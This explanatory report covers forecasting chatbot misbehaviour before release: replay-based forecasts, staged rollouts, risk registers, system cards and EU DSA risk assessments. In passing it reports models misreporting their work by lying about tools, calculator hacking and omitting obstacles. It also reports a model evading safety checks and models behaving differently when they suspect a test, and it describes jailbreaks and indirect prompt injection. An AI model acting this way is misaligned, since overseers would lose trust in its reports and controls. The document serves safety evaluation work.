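OpenAI announced its method for this in June 2026. The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
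2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and measure what share of the replies falls into each category. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

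The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only conversations with people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, leaving out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Another model graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine covered conduct, such as lying about tools or making up facts.

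They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test on challenging prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The challenging prompts covered nine categories, which gave 27 comparisons over three launches. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where neither the old nor the new model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted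 the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors around ten times bigger. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

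On the researchers' main statistical test, the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. These were eight of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot and three of the nine where they did not. A forecast is most useful to a developer when rates are about to change, but the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4.

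| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. For the example chatbot, an error of this size would mean expecting 17 cases a day and getting 352.

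The evidence for the method also depends on when the researchers made their forecasts. The set they registered on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, did not significantly beat either simpler method. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage became marginal (p = 0.047) after the researchers corrected two errors in the comparison figures. They caution against treating this last result as confirmatory. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

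To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from what it uses to serve users, and says it has since fixed this.

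Tools are harder to reproduce. If the example chatbot answered an old question about the schoolteacher again, a search today might find a newspaper's correction that did not exist at the time. The developer could save the original search results, but the new model might search for something else. For its coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate plausible tool responses. At first, a judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, nearly chance, once the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services.

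The audit in the third step would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period, and it was fairly common. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations. They concluded that no undiscovered kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 29 a day for the example chatbot. This bound is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed that the audit needs ten examples to notice a pattern and allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds.

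### Rarer failures and public data

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The example chatbot could have such a failure five times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the extra sampling. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks about a named person's crimes, and the chatbot makes false accusations in 0.3% of its answers to these requests and nowhere else. Replaying 10,000 such requests would produce about 30 false accusations. Multiplying 0.3% by one in 1,000 gives an overall rate of 3 per million. Measuring that rate as precisely without the extra sampling would take ten million replays. The estimate would be too low if the chatbot also made false accusations in answers to other requests. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a method that helps find the conversations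 most worth evaluating.

A developer launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay. To see whether public data could help, the researchers replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI found that the predictions were worst where use has changed most since then, especially in technical work and tasks for agents. The public Grok threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected would probably suit the example chatbot better, because they also contain public disputes with several participants.

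Outsiders also can't read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. For those kinds, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers may lose this advantage if future models reason less openly.

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break its harassment policy before any filters were applied, and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model.

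The Astra replay also casts doubt on one advantage of the method, that models rarely recognize a replay as a test. In the earlier study of chats, GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.8% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

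### New uses, adapting users and organised groups

A replay shows how a new model would answer messages that people sent to an old one. The table applies this method to the layers of the example chatbot's social ecosystem.

| Layer | What a replay can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The single conversation | A bad reply at any point that an old conversation reached | How the user reacts to that reply |
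| Groups of users | Tricks that people were already sharing | Tricks they invent after the launch |
| Automated accounts | How the model answers each account | That 500 accounts are burying a discussion |
| The host platform | Replies that would be harmful if many people saw them | Which replies the platform promotes |
| Web pages the chatbot reads | Errors caused by pages saved with the old conversation | Pages that someone plants later |
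| Feedback channels | Nothing | What organised ratings do to the next update |
| Other AI agents | How the model answers bots that were already active | What those bots do with the answer |

The method's clearest gap is new kinds of use. If the developer adds image editing to the example chatbot, no old conversation will contain a request to undress someone in a photograph. The method still worked when users' messages changed between successive GPT-5 models, but these were similar products. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

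Forecasts from past conversations may also miss how users adapt to the new model, though this gap is less certain. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several further exchanges did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This makes sense for average rates, since the sampled messages already include some from late in long conversations. The finding is less reassuring about a few determined users, because if the new model refuses a request that the old one granted, the old conversation doesn't show how the user would try to get round the refusal.

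A replay can also underestimate organised manipulation. If nobody ran a campaign during the sampled weeks, the forecast will not include the effects of one, however vulnerable the new model is. If someone did, the replay repeats that campaign at its original size and with the same tactics. The graders also judge each reply separately, so they would approve each of 500 polite replies under a politician's posts.

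A developer can adapt the method to test how the chatbot would handle a campaign. The developer could take 10,000 real questions about named people's crimes, add thirty coordinated posts to the search results for each, and compare the answers with those from an ordinary replay. If false accusations rose from 0.3% of the answers to 2%, the developer would know how badly the chatbot would handle a campaign, but not how likely a campaign is. Using real questions is an advantage over writing the whole test from scratch.

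Replays are good for finding failures that are common in ordinary conversations. The GPT-4o update flattered people often enough that replaying a few thousand conversations would probably have revealed the problem, if a grader had been checking for flattery. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary flattery, although two cover reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

### A/B tests and opt-in trials

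After replaying old conversations, a developer can try the new version on a limited number of real users. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, then compares the two groups over the same period. Using the same period matters because rates of misbehaviour change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more between weeks with the same model than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A developer comparing the weeks before and after a launch could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

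An A/B test needs many replies to detect a change in a rare failure. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a failure from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 replies. With 100,000 replies from each version, the developer would expect 10 failures from the old version and 20 from the new one, a gap that could be due to chance. With a million replies from each, the developer would expect 100 and 200, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Collecting a million replies from each version would take 20 days if each went to 5% of the example chatbot's users.

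The test also compares only what the developer chooses to measure. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update, for example, measured whether users liked it. With a public chatbot, people in one group can also read the replies that the other group receives. If the new version spreads a rumour, users of the old version will see it and may ask about it, so the two groups will look more alike than they should. The developer can reduce this problem by assigning whole communities to one version, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

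In an opt-in trial, people volunteer to use the new version early. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 such partners before releasing GPT-5.5. A trial this small gives little information about how often problems occur. If none of 200 volunteers met a certain problem, then by the rule of three it could still affect up to 1.5% of similar users, or 15,000 in a million. Volunteers also tend to be more interested in the product and more forgiving than other users. But they can explain what they were trying to do and find new uses that are missing from old conversations. With their permission, the developer can add their conversations to the next replay.

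### Staged release and stopping rules

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages within the company, restricting its use for a period before most staff could use it as a coding agent. The table shows what the example chatbot's developer could conclude if a particular failure did not occur during one stage of a public release.

| Stage | Replies | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at full scale |
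|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for 3 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% of users for 7 days | 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | 4 |
| 50% of users for 6 days | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These bounds assume that a grader checks every reply. If the developer relies on complaints, it will miss failures that users don't notice. Harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence, may not appear within 16 days.

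Before each stage, the developer should write down what would make it halt the release, because staff will find reasons to continue once the launch is under way. For the worst failures, such as telling someone who has taken an overdose not to call an ambulance, one confirmed case should be enough. Common failures need a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the developer tolerates harassment in 1 of 10,000 replies and the chatbot produces 50,000 replies a day during a stage. The developer should then expect about 5 cases a day. If it stops whenever there are 10 or more cases in a day, it has a 48% chance of stopping at least once in 20 days even if the true rate hasn't changed. Raising the threshold to 13 reduces that chance to 4%. If the true rate triples, the developer still has a 73% chance of detecting the increase on the first day and a 93% chance of detecting it within two days.

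The rule should also name the person who can stop the release and specify what happens next. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. At full scale, the example chatbot would post another million replies in that time, so its developer should rehearse the switch before the first stage.

### Why attackers may wait

A small release is a poor test of organised manipulation, because its size affects whether anyone attacks. If the developer chose 1% of accounts at random, only about two of the 200 vaccine campaigners would have access, and two people can't outvote ordinary readers on many topics. Even a group with full access would gain little from manipulating a chatbot that few people read. It would also have reason to save its best trick for the full launch, since using it early would give the developer time to fix the weakness.

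The rule of three does not apply to attacks. Three million replies without an attack campaign do not show that such campaigns are rare, because the next three million will reach a larger audience that attackers have more reason to manipulate. Microsoft's user studies before it released Tay had a similar weakness.

Opening the chatbot to everyone in one country would be a better test for coordinated misuse than opening it to 1% of accounts everywhere, because a local group could act together and its targets would be reading the replies. However, one country may not represent the others, and its residents would bear more of the risk. The developer could also hire a red team to run a campaign during a stage of the limited release, about an invented topic so that it doesn't mislead real readers.

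The developer should treat the first weeks after the full launch as another stage of the release. It could collect ratings during that time without training on them. If organised groups turned up, the developer would see what they were trying to do before their ratings had changed the model.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A staged release also lets the developer check its forecasts early. At the rate OpenAI predicted for calculator hacking, a first stage of 30,000 replies would probably contain one case or none, but at the actual rate it would contain about 11. A developer that compared the predicted and observed counts after three days would have found the error while 99% of users still had the old version.

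The developer has to compare each forecast with results measured under the same conditions. OpenAI's forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 described the model without its filters, so comparing it with the replies that users saw would make the forecast look too high. The developer should also score a forecast of no change, as OpenAI did, because a complicated method isn't worth using unless it is more accurate than that.

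Forecasts of organised campaigns will take much longer to check. Suppose a developer launches four updates a year and gives each a 20% chance of attracting a campaign. After five years it will have 20 forecasts and, if the forecasts were right, about four campaigns. But if the true chance were only 10%, the developer would still have a 13% chance of seeing four or more. Developers would learn faster if they pooled their records.

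## What developers write down before a launch

Developers can pool their records only if they wrote down before each launch what they expected to go wrong. Five documents would cover these expectations for the example chatbot, although companies divide and name them differently.

| Document | What it needs to contain | Who signs it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | One entry for each risk scenario, with a likelihood, a safeguard and an owner | The owner of each entry | Staff who build, test and monitor the chatbot |
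| Impact assessment | What the chatbot is for, whom it affects, and the benefits and harms for each group | The head of the product, after the safety team has reviewed it | Managers, and people who can speak for the groups affected |
| Launch decision | The options, the evidence on each side, any objections, and the conditions for going ahead | The executive who has the power to stop the launch | Staff who run the release, and later auditors |
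| System card | Tests, results, safeguards and known faults | The head of safety | Users, business customers, researchers and regulators |
| Later check | Which scenarios came true, and which failures nobody had listed | Someone who did not write the register | The team that plans the next launch |

If each register entry has a number and the other documents repeat it, a reader can follow a risk from when it was first suspected to what happened after launch. These documents can be short. New York City's one-page summary of its MyCity test was useless to the auditors, but one page would have been enough to list the questions, the answers and how many were wrong.

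The register lists failures one at a time, so readers can miss that several of them hurt the same people. A schoolteacher might appear in three entries (a false accusation, a flood of automated replies, and a correction that few people see), none of which looks serious enough to delay the launch. An impact assessment starts with the people who could be harmed, which makes it easier to see these failures together.

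In May 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems. It advises organisations to decide in advance when to do an assessment, who is responsible for it, which uses are sensitive enough to need more scrutiny, and who approves the result. The assessment describes the system, its data and the setting in which people will use it, then lists the benefits and harms for individuals, groups and society, including harms from failures and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified against it, though it can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the related standard on managing AI. Each organisation also decides for itself how much harm is acceptable, so a developer could follow the standard, record that its chatbot will probably defame some people,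 and still release it.

### A complete register entry

The entry below covers the vaccine campaign. All its figures are invented, but they use the same numbers of replies and ratings as before.

| Field | Entry 17: coordinated ratings on a vaccine |
|---|---|
| Cause | Campaigners recruit 200 volunteers in a group chat. |
| Path | Each volunteer gives a thumbs-down to one accurate reply about the vaccine every day. Ordinary readers leave about 20 ratings a day on the topic. The training team sees only overall totals, and the next update makes the answers vaguer. |
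| People harmed | Parents who put off a vaccination after reading a vague answer, their children, and people the children infect |
| Likelihood without safeguards | 10% in the first three months (range 5–20%). Basis: separate guesses by three raters. Nobody has published data on how often groups do this. |
| Severity | 7 out of 10 |
| Test | Train one update on normal ratings and another with 200 hostile ratings a day added. Ask each 5,000 questions about the vaccine. The test fails if clear, accurate answers fall by more than 2 percentage points. Result: from 94% to 71% without the safeguards, and from 94% to 93% with them. |
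| Safeguards | Ratings on health topics do not enter training. On other topics, only ratings that the developer requested at random count. |
| Remaining risk | About 1% in three months, with severity still 7. Basis: a 10% chance of a campaign, multiplied by a guessed 10% chance that the safeguards fail. The topic filter misses about 5% of replies on health. Entry 18 covers small topics other than health. |
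| Owner | The head of the training team, by name, with a named deputy |
| Warning sign | Ratings on the vaccine reach ten times their usual daily number. |
| Condition for withdrawal | If clear, accurate answers fall below 90% in the weekly check, the duty engineer restores the previous version the same day without asking for approval. If that does not help, the chatbot stops answering questions about the vaccine and links to the health service. |

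The likelihood is the least reliable figure in the entry, so developers write the basis for it alongside. A manager who saw only "10%" could mistake the estimate for a measurement.

Writing out the path also shows that requesting ratings at random works well against a group that spreads its ratings over all topics, but less well against one that focuses on a small topic. Suppose ordinary users hold 2,000 conversations a day about the vaccine. The developer asks for a rating after 1% of them, and a fifth of those users answer, which gives 4 ratings. If the 200 campaigners hold ten conversations each, they also get 20 requests. They answer them all and so supply 20 of the 24 ratings. In this entry, the developer therefore plans to keep all health ratings out of training, and a second entry covers the small topics where the weakness remains.

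The entry gives the risk with and without the safeguards so that readers can see how much depends on them. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff likewise assess the inherent risk, mitigate it, assess the residual risk and only then decide whether to accept it.

The 90% threshold for withdrawal is low enough that chance alone is unlikely to trigger it. With 5,000 answers a week and a true rate of 94%, the measured rate will usually fall within 0.7 percentage points of 94%.

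### Recording the decision

The record of the launch decision is the document most likely to embarrass a company later, so staff have good reason to keep it vague. A useful record of the GPT-4o decision would have quoted the uneasy testers, stated who overruled them and why, and been dated before the launch. Without such records, even OpenAI's staff would struggle to tell whether the company has kept its promise to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

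The record should also state in advance what the team will do if a test gives no clear answer. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of whether a variant trained without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. The variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate current models and because the targets were simulated people. Both are sound reasons to distrust the score, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score. A team under pressure to launch will tend to treat "inconclusive" as a pass unless it has already agreed on another response, such as a better test or a smaller first release.

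The record should also include the conditions for using a model. Before OpenAI let its staff use GPT-6 Astra widely, it required the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. It also paused any internal work with the model that did not comply with the new safeguards. Someone who reads that rule later can check whether the work stopped.

### What recent system cards cover

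The three leading American developers all published cards or similar reports for new models in autumn 2026. The reports all discuss at length how the models could help with weapons and hacking, but they differ in what else they cover.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself, and "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces OpenAI's list of main findings, several of them unflattering. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They also became worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse.

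Anthropic covers ordinary users in more detail. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on suicide, eating disorders, child safety, political bias and elections. Anthropic also reports that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and more often followed instructions to lie when it rated the harm as low. This matters to the developer of the example chatbot, whose own instructions could also lead the model to lie. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic presented the next version's alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment. This saves regular readers time, but newcomers have to find the earlier document first.

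Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides misuse into weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and has a separate chapter on loss of control. The assessment of manipulation against Google's main threshold takes up about 11 pages, compared with five for weapons and two for cybersecurity. The earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered four areas of severe risk and described only an exploratory approach to misalignment.

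Most of the scores in these cards don't estimate how likely a failure is in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its challenging prompts and its tests for teenagers are not representative of such use. The main exception is OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations. Anthropic gives one observed frequency, which is that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or started other agents with those checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored inside the company.

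Anthropic rates the gravest risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment, in words rather than numbers. It raised its rating from "very low" to "low" and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The explanation is useful, but nobody can check the rating against events. If "very low" means a one in 10,000 chance per year and "low" means one in 1,000, a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely under either.

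**Launch decisions.** Each company mostly explains why its rules allowed a launch by matching a level of ability with a set of safeguards. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that outside testers contribute to its launch decisions. But in the opening summaries of the GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 cards, neither company names the people who decided, reports an objection, or says how close the decision was.

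**Effects beyond one conversation.** The cards cover some of the outer layers. OpenAI's Astra card has a section on unintended communication between agents, including how the model responds to messages from agents outside its task. OpenAI also tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks and its predecessor 96.23%, so out of 1,000 similar attempts about 2 would succeed instead of 38. This resistance protects the example chatbot from a page with hidden instructions to recommend a certain bank, but it may not protect against a page that gives a false helpline number, because that page contains no instructions to resist.

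Anthropic's test of influence campaigns and Google's work on manipulation go further, but both concern models manipulating people. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its threshold on a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". The 200 vaccine campaigners fall outside that definition because they are people manipulating a chatbot. The summaries of the Astra and Fable 5.1 cards do not mention organised rating either.

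A card for a general model can't describe every product that other companies build on it, so whoever builds the product has to write a card too. The developer can't simply copy the supplier's results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A developer who uses different instructions might not get that improvement.

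### Audits of the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in late 2025 by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their main model. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be due to harder questions, because the researchers had changed many of their criteria. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release. A planner would need the information about use and effects to learn from another company's launch.

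In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined the coverage of social impact in 186 reports that developers published with their models and in 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better, but they cannot find out where a company got its data or how it treats its content moderators. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators ask for them.

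Both studies measure disclosure, and a company can disclose a great deal about a dangerous product. They also predate the current cards. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's current cards fuller than OpenAI's, and in *GPT-5.6* called that model's card "a light read" that lacked many things an Anthropic card would include. But a longer card is not always easier to use. The Fable 5.1 card has over 200 pages, and a developer who needs to know how the model handles rumours about teachers may give up before finding out.

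### Checking the documents after launch

Companies already correct their cards. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in the month of its release. It replaced health scores from a misconfigured test and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures that named the wrong model. Dated change logs like these let readers see what a company believed at launch, which they could not do if the company made corrections without disclosing them.

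Three months after launch, the example chatbot's developer could check the register's predictions by marking whether each scenario happened. The team should compare the results with the likelihoods it estimated with safeguards in place. If 30 entries each gave a likelihood of 10%, about three of those scenarios should have happened. If nine did, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because accurate estimates would produce nine or more only about once in 500 times, provided the scenarios are independent.

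The reviewer should then look in the register for each serious failure that users and staff reported. A missing entry points to a gap in the workshop or the diagram, while an entry with no test points to a problem with priorities.

### Automated risk review at Meta

This paperwork takes staff time, and companies would like software to do more of it. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product changes for risks to privacy and society. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before it launched. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. According to NPR, Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content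 and falsehoods.

Former employees objected that the changes would let more products launch with less scrutiny. One former executive told NPR that this meant "you're creating higher risks". Another pointed out that product managers are not privacy experts and that companies judge them on how quickly they launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. The company told staff it needed fewer people in some roles because of its progress with technical controls.

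Meta's defence depends on the software sorting the changes correctly. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year, of which 20 carry a serious risk. The software approves 900 changes automatically, including two of the 20. If people check a random 5% of the automatic approvals, they will review 45 changes and have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two risky ones. Human reviewers also miss things, especially with 1,000 forms to read, so automation could still be an improvement if it gave them more time for the other 100.

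The questionnaire is a greater weakness because the people who want to launch fill it in. A team that adds rating buttons may truthfully answer that the buttons collect no new personal data. Both the team and the software will miss the risk from vaccine campaigners unless the questionnaire covers what strangers' ratings can change. Software would be safer if it could send a change to human reviewers but not approve one.

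### Whether to publish

Publication lets people outside the company check its reasoning. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, and Mowshowitz disputes how OpenAI interprets those results. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve, so similar scores would mean that OpenAI is falling behind. Nobody could have made that argument if OpenAI had published only its conclusion. But outside readers still depend on the company's choice of tests and its measurements, so they can spot weak arguments more easily than omitted evidence.

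One objection is that the documents help attackers. This is true when they describe a jailbreak or a filter weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. The vaccine entry contains two such details. Campaigners who knew that the alarm goes off at ten times the usual number of ratings would stay below that, and they could also target the replies about health that the topic filter misses if they knew which ones those were.

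Publication can also change what people write. Mowshowitz remarks that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong", though they look exactly as one would expect. A company that fears lawsuits may list every conceivable risk in general terms so that it can point to a warning whatever happens. Staff may soften an entry in the internal register if they think a journalist or a court will read it. Softening is more harmful, because the team needs those entries to be blunt.

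These objections apply to some parts of the documents more than others. Anthropic released its August 2026 risk report with redactions. A developer can do the same and show the full version to outside assessors who have no stake in the launch. For the vaccine entry, the developer could publish the scenario, the test, both results and the fact that health ratings are not used in training, while keeping the alarm's threshold and the filter's errors private. Publishing the scenario would give away little, since the rating buttons appear under every reply and campaigners can guess what they are for.

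## What the law requires before a launch

The law requires some developers to write a risk assessment, and regulators can fine them if it is missing or careless. Most of the rules in this section require the developer to assess certain risks before launch and then keep the result or hand it over. None of them requires official permission to launch a chatbot. Which rules apply depends mainly on who built the model, how many people use the chatbot, and whether children use it.

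### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act (DSA), sets its strictest rules for very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks from the design of their service and its "related systems", or from how people use it. These risks include illegal content, threats to elections and public security, and harm to fundamental rights, public health, minors and mental well-being.

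A company must assess the risks of its service when the rules first apply to it, at least once a year after that, and before it deploys any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The last requirement matters most for launch planning, because without it a feature released just after an annual assessment could run for almost a year before anyone assessed it. The assessment must also be specific to the service and consider how severe and probable each risk is.

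The regulation does not define "critical impact", and a company may not know whether a feature will have one until it has assessed the feature. If Article 34 had applied to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company might have decided in good faith that the update needed no assessment, because its offline tests looked good. A company can reduce this problem by briefly screening every new feature and recording why it did or did not go on to a full assessment.

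Article 34 also requires companies to analyse how intentional manipulation of the service affects the risks, including through inauthentic use and automated exploitation. One person running 500 automated accounts that tag the example chatbot under a politician's posts clearly counts. The 200 vaccine campaigners are a harder case because they use their own accounts and may hold sincere opinions, so their ratings are neither automated nor obviously inauthentic. They are still manipulating the service on purpose, and an assessment that considered only fake accounts would miss them.

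The company sends its report to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and keeps the supporting documents for at least three years. It publishes the report after an independent audit and can remove confidential parts. Fines can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a hybrid service because it answers prompts partly by searching the web.

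OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which includes completing its first assessment. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December 2026. After the first assessment, OpenAI must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact before deploying it.

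It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT in other ways. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. On that reading, OpenAI could leave out of the assessment a conversation in which a teenager describes suicidal thoughts and the model replies without searching.

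Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would bring it into the assessment. This seems the better reading, because a user sees one product and often can't predict whether it will search, and Article 34 expressly includes algorithmic systems. But the Commission has designated only part of a service before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

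### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children. Grok produced images that showed them undressed or in sexual poses, and the images spread on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be lower.

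A developer could have foreseen this because "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, already existed. Users needed only simple text prompts, so a red team asked to look for the problem would very likely have found it. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), an investigation opened on 26 January 2026 is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission is also examining whether X carried out a separate risk assessment of those functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. The second question should be easier to settle, because the Commission can check its own files for the report without having to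 judge the quality of the assessment.

Vergnolle found that none of three annual risk reports X produced under the DSA mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Across the reports, X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. A company that thinks about minors only as users will overlook a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

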